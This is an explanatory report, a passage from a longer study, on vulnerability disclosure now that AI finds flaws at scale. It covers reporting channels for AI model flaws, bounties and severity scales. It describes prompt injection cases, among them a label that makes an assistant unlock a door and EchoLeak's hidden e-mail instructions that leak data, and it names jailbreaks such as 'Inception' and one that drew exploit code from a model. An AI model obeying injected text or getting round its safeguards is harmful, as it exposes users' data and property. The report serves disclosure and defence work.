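### Do reports still deserve special treatment?

Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that vulnerability reports probably no longer deserve special treatment. When he led the security team for the Go programming language, he taught new members that they were an exception to the rule that open-source maintainers may ignore bug reports. Maintainers owed security researchers a prompt answer and credit, because protecting users depended on researchers reporting a flaw and keeping it secret until maintainers had fixed it.

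Valsorda thinks AI has made both much less valuable. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models as the researcher. The scarce resource is now the ability to tell which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. Reading a security inbox is about as productive as reading a model's raw output. Valsorda would spend the time on triage, fast fixes and prevention, with AI checks that run automatically on every code change.

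This challenges FIRST's argument that good relations with finders bring early warning, and the assumption behind embargoes that keeping a flaw secret keeps it from attackers. Valsorda's argument doesn't affect the framework's advice on triage, remediation and the vendor's own testing. He also makes an exception for researchers whom the maintainers already trust, so FIRST's faster handling for proven finders would still make sense.

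Some evidence suggests that several finders now reach the same flaw. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the security company Wiz found it independently. But one case doesn't show how common this is. Valsorda concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models yet, and expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. Until they do, a finder with a better model may know something the vendor doesn't.

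The argument applies better to open-source code than to a doorbell. The student found the password flaw by trying the device on her own Wi-Fi, and a model that reads the phone app's code could miss it. The company may not have the chip maker's code to scan.

Google's figures suggest that keeping quiet about a flaw still has value. Attackers exploited 127 vulnerabilities in 2025, or about 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month. Previously unknown flaws rose from eight to 11 a month, which accounts for three of the seven extra cases. The other four or so were flaws that somebody had already published. Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that vendors had already patched and disclosed, and suspect that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements. If attackers could find everything they needed with their own models, they would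 have less reason to wait for the vendor's announcement. The same figures support Valsorda's call for faster repairs, because customers have less time to install a patch once it is public.

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Emily Fox (2026) argues that the older approach, a process run by people and based on trust, is still needed despite the speed at which AI finds vulnerabilities and creates exploits. ("Vulnpocalypse" is a nickname for the flood of new flaws.) This argument keeps the assumption behind FIRST's services for finders and coordination, that good relations between people are worth the time they take.

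Red Hat has a practical reason to hold this view, because it packages code that other people write and relies on them to warn it before they publish. In the Dirty Frag case, that warning came too late. But trust takes months to build, and a team that gets 200 reports a month will have no history with most of the people who sent them. If it answers only the finders it trusts, it will never reply to newcomers like the student with the doorbell.

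Valsorda and Fox both take trust into account, and disagree mainly about what a vendor owes strangers. A reasonable compromise for the doorbell company would be to promise every finder a quick first look, and reserve regular updates and negotiated dates for reports that pass it. The student would still get an answer, and someone who sends 40 unchecked AI findings would get a short reply to each.

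### Filters, proof and limits

The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, set a more drastic limit in June 2026, when it announced that it would close its vulnerability reporting channels for a month. Valsorda at first argued that this went too far because dropping a security report felt wrong, but then could find no argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

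Closing the reporting channel gives a team time to catch up but doesn't change how fast reports arrive once it reopens. A hypothetical team with 400 hours of capacity and 600 hours of incoming work each month could clear two months of backlog in one closed month, but it would have to close again two months later. This assumes that finders don't save their reports for the day the channel reopens.

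A commercial vendor has less freedom to do this. EU law requires the doorbell company to report active exploitation, and a customer who notices an attack needs a way to tell the company. If the company pauses ordinary reports, it should keep a separate address open for reports of flaws that attackers are already using.

Automated triage is less drastic. Suppose the invented team uses an AI model to screen its 200 reports, and the model correctly rejects 90% of the invalid ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. The analysts would receive 19 valid reports and 18 invalid ones, which would take 264 hours. The team could then keep up, but it would miss one real flaw a month, and the finder who reported it may publish after an automated rejection. The team could use its 136 spare hours to check 68 of the 163 rejected reports by hand. If it picked them at random, it would have about a 42%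 chance of finding the valid one. It would do better to check the reports that describe the most harm.

Attackers could also try to manipulate the model's output. FIRST previewed a June 2026 conference talk by Cheng-Lin Yang and Lily Chen of the security company CyCraft about documents that manipulate AI-generated analysis. A single malicious file can change the analysis the security team receives. Vulnerability reports are files from strangers, so a screening model shouldn't be able to close a case or open other reports.

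Proof requirements shift some of the checking to the finder. The company might refuse to start a full investigation until it receives a working demonstration that an analyst can run on an isolated doorbell. To handle 200 reports, 20 of them valid, in 400 hours, the invented team has to reject each invalid report in 53 minutes instead of two hours. An analyst could easily save that much time when a demonstration plainly fails. Analysts should be able to waive the rule for customers who can't write code. The rule may become less useful as AI models get better at writing demonstrations, although a working demonstration is good evidence whoever wrote it.

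The company could also limit how many unresolved reports each new finder may have. If one account sends 80 of the 200 reports, a limit of five removes 75 from the queue and saves up to 150 hours of work. The limit would encourage the sender to choose the five best. A sender can get around it by opening more accounts. A finder with six real flaws may take the sixth elsewhere, so the limit should rise as soon as the first few reports prove valid.

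None of these measures reduces the work on real flaws. If valid reports double to 40, they alone take 480 hours, and the team falls behind even with a perfect filter. The company then has to hire people, speed up repairs, or accept that some flaws will wait. AI models that write and test patches could reduce the 12 hours each flaw takes, but an engineer still has to check that the patched doorbell works.

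### When the finder is an AI company

AI developers now produce some of these reports and face the same shortage of people. Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software projects, but its staff could review only about 6,000. At that rate, about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years.

Anthropic normally has people check a finding before it goes to the maintainers. According to its *About this dashboard*, it also considers how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have. It records a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. When the details become public, anyone can check them against the hash, which could help settle who knew of the flaw first.

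In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which periodically scans open-source projects for free if they sign up. The model's reports go straight to the maintainers without a human check. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that this solves Anthropic's problem by moving triage to the maintainers, and helps them only if they have time for it. Anthropic partly accepts the point, saying in its own *OSS Scanner* that it built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

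The arrangement seems fair as long as it stays voluntary. If a flaw waits two years for Anthropic's reviewers, anyone else who finds it in that time can exploit it, and the maintainers know their code better than the reviewers do. But a project should estimate the work before it joins. If the team in our example received 50 unreviewed reports a month and half were valid, handling them all would take 350 hours, nearly all the time the team has.

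OpenAI has concentrated on a small number of critical flaws in very widely used software. Its plan grew out of two months of work on the PHP flaws, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a workaround, for example, while a security company writes rules to block attacks.
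3. Governments join the response. For PHP, they included CISA and the White House's Super Intelligence Force.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, more distributors and operators hear about the flaw.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Most of this resembles FIRST's advice on coordination. OpenAI adds AI testing of the patch, a separate stage for governments, and published criteria for early notice. The criteria are an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep the information confidential. Early notice still carries the usual risk of leaks, and OpenAI is asking for advice on how long the secrecy should last.

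The PHP response isn't an independent test of OpenAI's plan, because OpenAI based the plan on it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition in which PHP's maintainers led the repairs and partners such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before publication. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, was less impressed and wrote in the headline that the community "stumbled across the finish line".

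The plan also takes a lot of work for each flaw. OpenAI expects similar discoveries to "increase sharply in the coming months", and a coalition that spent two months on PHP can't do the same for hundreds of projects. The plan leaves the final decision on early notice to the maintainers. That respects their authority, but it also means they have to assess a list of companies and governments while writing the patch.

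## Where can outsiders report flaws in AI models?

Suppose the doorbell company adds an AI assistant that talks to visitors, answers the owner's questions and can unlock the front door. The company rents the model behind it from an AI developer. Within a week, the student finds four problems:

- The assistant gives her dangerous advice about rewiring the doorbell.
- She makes up a story that gets it to explain something the developer trained it to refuse, which is a jailbreak.
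- She holds a parcel label with printed instructions up to the camera, and the assistant unlocks the door. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions.
- She changes a number in a web address and can read another customer's conversations on the developer's server.

Researchers increasingly call all four of these "flaws". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. A PSIRT would recognise the server bug as a vulnerability, and probably the parcel label too, but it might not consider the wiring advice its responsibility.

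The student may therefore need to report the flaws through four different channels. If the model came from OpenAI, the wiring advice would go to a content-reporting form, the parcel label to a safety bounty programme and the server bug to a security bounty programme. The jailbreak would fit neither bounty, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of jailbreak. The division is practical because the people who repair servers don't usually train models, but the student can't see who does what inside the company. She should also tell the doorbell company, because it decided to let a chatbot control a lock.

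### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google), and the others to security organisations, incident databases and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academic researchers. They identified five problems:

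- Finders often don't know where to report. Many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The rules also vary: three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.
- It is hard to tell what each system accepts. Some take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they sort harms into categories that don't match.
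- The forms request very different information. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers want to know the model's version and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms record only the model's name.
- Reports rarely travel beyond the first recipient. If several developers' models have the same flaw, the finder usually has to tell each of them.
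- Few systems explain what to do about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. Only one of the 12 forms, from the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on it.

A finder who reports one flaw to OpenAI's security programme, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC must fill in at least 30 fields, many of them with the same facts. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

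The figure of eight systems that coordinate with others may overstate how much sharing happens, because it counts organisations that have a process for sharing reports. Three of the eight are developers' programmes, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The survey is also going out of date quickly. The researchers looked at Anthropic's form in July 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed what appears to be the same programme to new reports and directed finders to its bug bounty instead.

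### How FLARE-AI sorts and sends a report

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form that accepts reports about any AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If so, the form stops and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. The other two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Together they produce four kinds of report:

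| | Someone could use it maliciously | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident: a burglar used a parcel label to get in | Real-world incident: an owner followed the wiring advice and got a shock |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability: the student opened her own door with a label | Hazard: the assistant gives the advice, but nobody has followed it |

This is easier than making the student choose between "hazard" and "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues define both as conditions that may lead to an incident, and explain that safety engineers tend to say "hazard" while security professionals tend to say "vulnerability".

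The form then shows only the fields that fit the answers. Six are required, and the finder can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw. The finder can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients and let FLARE-AI deliver it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws to steal.

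The short version may not be enough for the recipient. Steps to reproduce the flaw are optional in FLARE-AI, but Anthropic won't pay a bounty for a flaw it can't reproduce, so the student would do better to include them.

The developers of FLARE-AI made several changes to its form after the consultations. Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters people might do little harm to one person but a lot across millions, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and society. The developers also renamed "policy violations" as "potential policy violations", because the original label sounded as if the finder was admitting wrongdoing.

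CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed to the design of FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues write that several of these organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. But when Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only "a few organizations". It connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating vulnerability reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A finder who selects a developer from the list should still check that the report arrived.

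There is little evidence yet about how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and identified confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. The tests showed that people could use the form, and the team fixed some of its faults. Longpre and colleagues leave the more important questions to future research, including whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage.

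Easier reporting could also worsen the shortage of reviewers. If a finder spends a few minutes on an invalid report and sends it to 20 recipients who each spend two hours on it, they spend 40 hours in total. The security researchers foresaw part of this problem and suggested software that recognises near-identical reports. Recipients could also agree that one of them will check a shared report first.

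### What the developers accept

This table compares the main public programmes at three developers. The details for Google come from Longpre and colleagues. A dash marks a point that OpenAI's announcement or the survey doesn't cover.

| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anthropic Bug Bounty | Google's AI bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Hijacked agents and other harmful actions by agents; leaks of proprietary information; ways around account controls | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Security and privacy attacks, extraction of model weights, and three of Google's four categories of prompt attack |
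| Content problems | Mostly excluded; a separate form takes content reports | Excluded; finders e-mail a separate address | Separate channels |
| Promised response | — | Acknowledgement within three business days | — |
| Rewards | Paid | Paid, for the first report that Anthropic can reproduce | Paid |
| Legal protection | — | No legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy | — |
| Date checked | July 2026 | June 2026 | January 2026 |

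Microsoft also runs a bounty programme for AI, which Longpre and colleagues mention but didn't include among the 12 systems.

OpenAI (2026) launched its safety programme in March for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It focuses mainly on agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf. The parcel label would be a good example if OpenAI made the door assistant. OpenAI requires this kind of attack to work at least half the time, which keeps out flukes but also excludes some attacks that would be useful to an attacker. If a burglar's label worked one time in ten, showing it to the camera ten times would give about a 65% chance of getting in, assuming independent attempts. OpenAI allows exceptions for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and specific steps would fix them.

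The same teams handle OpenAI's safety and security bounties and can move a report from one to the other, so finders who choose the wrong programme do not have to start again.

Under its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (confident statements that are false), and asks finders to send safety issues and jailbreaks to the address "modelbugbounty". On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic gives a different address, "usersafety", for the same kinds of report. An outsider can't tell which is better. Longpre and colleagues found this sort of confusion.

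Prompt injection falls somewhere between Anthropic's categories, and the policy doesn't mention it by name, so finders have to guess whether an injection counts as a vulnerability. One that gets Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to run a command without the user's permission probably would, but one that only changes an answer probably wouldn't. The policy gives more guidance on reporting ways around Claude Code's permission prompt. Anthropic warns that it is already working on a general fix for these and that new reports will probably be duplicates, so finders can decide whether more testing is worthwhile.

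Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but the policy doesn't clearly extend this promise to people who e-mail a jailbreak, which may matter in practice. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". The researcher later found that one still worked with the same prompts, and says Anthropic didn't answer the follow-up reports. This is one person's account, retold by a Greek news site, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic usually treats finders. Still, a promised reply date would give such a researcher a deadline to hold the company to.

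### Jailbreaks by invitation

Developers pay for some jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' output. Anthropic was about to test such a process with HackerOne, open only to invited researchers.

These programmes mostly seek universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's protections on many topics. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. OpenAI has made its bounty for biological risks a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher has to defeat a challenge that OpenAI has written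 in advance.

A fixed challenge makes the result easy to judge, and a private programme limits knowledge of working jailbreaks to people the company has vetted. But the programme does little for the student, who wasn't looking for a jailbreak and has no invitation. She can apply to join, but her story about the doorbell probably has nothing to do with biological weapons. The programme would pay $50,000 for a jailbreak on that subject and nothing for one on another, even if both exploited the same weakness in the model.

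### Who can tell several developers at once?

A jailbreak might work on models from five companies. A coordinator can contact all of them, as it would for a flaw in a shared chip. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports and pass them to the right parties. FLARE-AI can pass reports on, but it has no staff to test a flaw or negotiate a publication date.

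Outsiders can report flaws in AI models to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. The institute started an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023, and the team was fully operational that October. In *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the institute invited researchers and developers to report attacks on AI systems, and vulnerabilities in them, through CERT/CC's existing form.

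The team handles only some kinds of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reported that the team concentrates on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. It handles ordinary software vulnerabilities, weaknesses that let attackers manipulate machine learning, and flaws that allow combined attacks on software and AI. The server bug and the parcel label could both qualify, but the wiring advice probably wouldn't unless someone could deliberately trigger it.

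After six months, the team's leaders concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing security processes should adapt to them. They found that the complexity of AI systems makes triage harder and that tools for finding the flaws weren't good enough. Lauren McIlvenny, one of the leaders, expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change. Neither Carnegie Mellon's announcements nor the magazine's report gives the number of cases, so outsiders can't tell from them how much work the team could take on if FLARE-AI became popular.

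When a report reaches VINCE from FLARE-AI, people from CERT/CC and the AI team review it. If they think it justifies further action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE identifier or publish a vulnerability note, CERT/CC's version of an advisory.

CERT/CC has already coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks that many security bounties would reject. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked on several companies' services. One was called "Inception", and the researcher in iGuRu.gr's story says a jailbreak of the same name still worked on Claude in 2026. If it is the same jailbreak, the case shows the limits of a coordinator's power. CERT/CC can tell the developer and the public about a flaw, but it can't make the developer fix it.

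The CERT/CC note also quotes a promise from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to "continue to improve the model's security protection capabilities". The statement addresses one case and gives finders no permanent reporting channel or deadline. Flaws in open-weight models also require wider notification than flaws in most models, because other companies run their own copies. A report to DeepSeek alone might not reach a firm that had downloaded the model and built a doorbell assistant on it.

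Developers could do more to alert each other to flaws that outsiders report. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Yet the company's old disclosure programme asked finders to report separately to every affected organisation. Its current bounty policy lets Anthropic share report details with third parties, so it could contact the other developers when a finder doesn't know whom to tell.

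A proposed exchange called SAFE would let companies share news of incidents involving AI agents. Channel Dive reports that members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. They would also tell customers within 72 hours about a credible exposure of their data. This would help developers learn from each other's failures, but members would report their own incidents, so it wouldn't give the student another place to report a flaw.

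### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases so that researchers and policymakers can see patterns. They differ in what they collect and in how much work they demand from the person reporting:

| System | What it collects | Fields on the form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that have appeared in the news | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms | 10 |
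| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures and vulnerabilities, sorted under security, ethics and performance | 13–19 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Deliberate attacks on AI systems | 53 |
| OECD framework | Incidents and hazards, in a common format for different countries | 29 |

Two other systems in the survey accept reports about any company's AI but aren't databases of this kind. Mozilla's 0DIN pays finders and coordinates with the affected vendors. CISA's form is for cybersecurity incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure.

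The OECD's framework had no public form when Longpre and colleagues studied it, though some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally.

A database entry doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw. If a burglar has already used the parcel-label trick and newspapers have covered it, the AI Incident Database is a good place to record the case, and the entry may help someone designing a future door assistant. If only the student knows about the trick, she should tell the developer and the doorbell company first, because a public entry could teach it to burglars. FLARE-AI partly allows for this difference, since it is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information.

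### Should content problems go to security teams?

Anthropic says it excludes model content because its programme is meant to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code. OpenAI doesn't want to pay for bypasses of its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as making a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. For unusual cases, it also wants the problem to have a specific fix. Engineers can fix a server bug by changing a few lines of code, but there may be no equivalent fix for a model that sometimes gives bad advice.

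The volume of reports is probably another concern. Millions of people can get a chatbot to produce something objectionable, and offering the public a reward for each case could bring in so many reports that staff overlook those about stolen data. Security analysts may also lack the expertise to judge whether medical advice is dangerous.

Stanford CRFM argues that developers should consider extending their bounties to safety and trustworthiness. Futurism reports that the researchers Michael Fire and Lior Rokach told the developers of leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some developers didn't reply, and others said jailbreaks were outside their bounty programmes. Longpre and colleagues cite a study of AI vendors' policies by Piao, Li and Woods (2026), which found that many vendors had no clearly defined channel for reporting flaws.

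The developers are right that reports of rude answers don't belong in the same queue as reports of stolen data. Their argument is much weaker for universal jailbreaks, and the private bounties suggest that they know this, since a company wouldn't offer $50,000 for a flaw it considered trivial. They could keep separate teams but give outsiders a single address, acknowledge every report, and reward only the serious ones. OpenAI's arrangement for moving reports between its two bounties is a step in this direction.

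*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection among the main obstacles for outside evaluators and recommends that developers adopt safe harbours. Anthropic has one, and each report stays under the policy in force when it was sent. But the safe harbour covers research into "vulnerabilities" under a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who tests the model's refusals and e-mails the results, as Anthropic asks, can't be sure of being covered.

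The policy also asks finders not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until Anthropic gives written permission, and sets no time limit. Finders may report similar flaws to other companies, but it is less clear whether they may send the original report to CERT/CC, or to several recipients through FLARE-AI. Anthropic could settle both questions by adding jailbreak research to the safe harbour and stating that finders may always tell coordinators.

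## How much of the framework works for flaws in AI models?

Once a report about an AI model reaches someone who can act on it, the PSIRT process can handle some flaws with almost no changes. It works best when an attacker uses the model to steal data or take an action, since PSIRTs already deal with that kind of damage. It works much less well when the only problem is the model's answer.

### EchoLeak

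EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads a user's e-mails and company files to answer questions. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. If Copilot later used that e-mail to answer a question, it could pass confidential information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which installed a fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory with the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Security published its research. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, which is Critical. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*,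 Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything.

A PSIRT would recognise every step, but the repair was slow. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through the affected apps, which failed because there were too many routes and the AI behaved unpredictably.

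Other repairs to AI agents have been much faster. SecurityWeek describes AgentForger, a flaw that gave attackers a hidden agent with access to a victim's connected accounts. The security company Zenity reported it to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it by 8 June. In an earlier case, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked ChatGPT Agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The ordinary flaws may have made that repair easier, because blocking any necessary step stops the attack.

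Closing the EchoLeak case didn't end this type of attack. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another command injection flaw in Copilot, which also scored 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). The two flaws may have had different causes, but a PSIRT that handles prompt injection should expect it to recur.

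### Which services carry over?

The table rates all 28 services in the FIRST framework for their fit with model flaws. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Services | Fit | What changes for a model flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.4, 1.5 Stakeholders and internal communications | Good | The list adds the people who train the model and the companies that build on it |
| 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 Finders, community and rewards | Good | Many finders have no security background |
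| 2.1, 2.2 Reported and unreported flaws | Good | People often post jailbreaks on social media |
| 2.3 Component monitoring | Partial | An ordinary component list omits training data and base models |
| 2.4 The vendor's own testing | Good | Testers attack the model as well as the code |
| 3.1 Qualification | Poor | The team needs criteria for behaviour |
| 3.2 Established finders | Good | Little |
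| 3.3 Reproduction | Partial | The result is a rate |
| 4.1 Release planning | Partial | The developer can update its own servers at once but can't update downloaded models |
| 4.2 Remediation | Poor | A remedy may make the flaw rarer without removing it |
| 4.3 Incident handling | Good | Someone needs authority to withdraw the model |
| 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Notification, coordination and disclosure | Partial | One method may work on several developers' models, often without a CVE identifier |
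| 1.7, 2.5, 4.4, 5.4 Metrics | Partial | Counts of fixed flaws mean little without success rates |
| 6.1–6.5 Training and feedback | Good | Security staff learn to test models, and model researchers learn about disclosure |

The student's jailbreak, the made-up story that got the doorbell assistant to explain something it should refuse, tests the weaker rows.

### How do you reproduce a jailbreak?

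The developer first has to know which system the finder used, including its version and how she accessed it. Longpre and colleagues add that developers want to know the finder's location, because laws differ by location. The doorbell company adds its own instructions to the rented model, so the analyst should try the jailbreak with and without them. If the jailbreak works only with those instructions, the company may be able to fix the problem itself.

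If an analyst enters the student's prompts once and the model refuses, that is weak evidence against her report. A jailbreak that works 30% of the time fails on a single try 70% of the time, and an analyst who gave up after five failed tries would wrongly reject about 17% of such reports.

Suppose the analyst runs the prompts 100 times and the jailbreak works 30 times. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 22% to 40%. (If analysts repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.) Three successes in ten tries would also give an estimate of 30%, but with an interval of about 11% to 60%. A test that small can confirm that the flaw exists, but it's nearly useless for checking whether a remedy has helped.

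The calculation assumes that each try is independent, so the analyst has to start a new conversation each time and keep the version and settings the same. Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as success. If two reviewers agree that 26 of 100 tries produced harmful answers but disagree about another eight, the measured rate could be from 26% to 34%, before accounting for sampling error.

An attack that works 30% of the time is still dangerous because the attacker can try again, as with the parcel label. In five tries, the attacker would succeed at least once about 83% of the time.

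### What would a bug bar for behaviour need?

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI systems, which MSRC, its security response centre, uses when sorting reports. These are some of its entries:

| Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|
| Injected instructions steal another user's data or act for that user, with no click | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click something | Important |
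| Injected instructions only change the model's output | Content-related issue |
| Someone corrupts the training of a model whose output other users see | Critical |
| Someone corrupts a model that affects only that person | Low |
| Someone copies a confidential model through its answers | Critical |
| Someone reconstructs confidential training data | Important |
| Someone extracts the model's standing instructions | Not in scope |

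Under these rules the parcel label is probably Critical, because it makes the assistant unlock another person's door without any action by the owner. The jailbreak only changes the output, so Microsoft assesses it under its principles for responsible AI and gives it no severity level in this classification.

CVSS doesn't help much either. The student didn't break into anyone's account, alter any data or stop any service, so an analyst could answer "none" to all three questions about damage. The formula then gives a score of 0, whether the model explained how to pick a lock or how to make a weapon.

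A bug bar for behaviour would have to cover at least these points:

- which rule the model broke, in words clear enough for two reviewers to usually agree
- how many successes in how many tries count as a confirmed flaw
- how much the answer adds to what people can already find elsewhere
- how many other subjects the same method works on
- who could be hurt, including people who have never used the product.

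Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a dispute that showed what can happen without agreed criteria. Three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities.

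*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic and the administration were still disputing the severity in late June. Anthropic had called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed the credibility of the company that reported it. Both could have been right, because a credible company can report a minor flaw.

Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily attackers can get hold of it. The total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

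The first question matters most, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically rates CJS-0. In Anthropic's example, someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, but it now rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The rule makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but a weakness that many developers share can rate lower because they share it. If five models have the same dangerous jailbreak, each developer can argue that its own adds nothing to what the other four already allow.

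Another problem is that a jailbreak scores zero on the last question if a trusted finder keeps the method confidential, so a finder who cooperates lowers the score and perhaps the urgency of the repair. The developer could avoid this by setting its deadline as if the method were about to become public.

CNAS proposes similar questions but adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. That would be useful for agents. Neither scale would settle the student's case, because Anthropic's covers only cyberattacks and CNAS designed its questions for government decisions about serious incidents. But if she got the assistant to explain something she could find in a library book, a similar scale for other subjects would probably rate her case as informational.

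It also matters who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a reason to rate jailbreaks too low, since they like to advertise models that withstand testing. It calls for published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign the decision and include it in published totals. Both writers work on outside testing of models and could benefit from such a system, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. A head of engineering who rates flaws in the company's own doorbells has a similar conflict.

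### Filters, instructions, retraining and withdrawal

After the analyst confirms the jailbreak, the developer can choose among four main remedies. The speeds here are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
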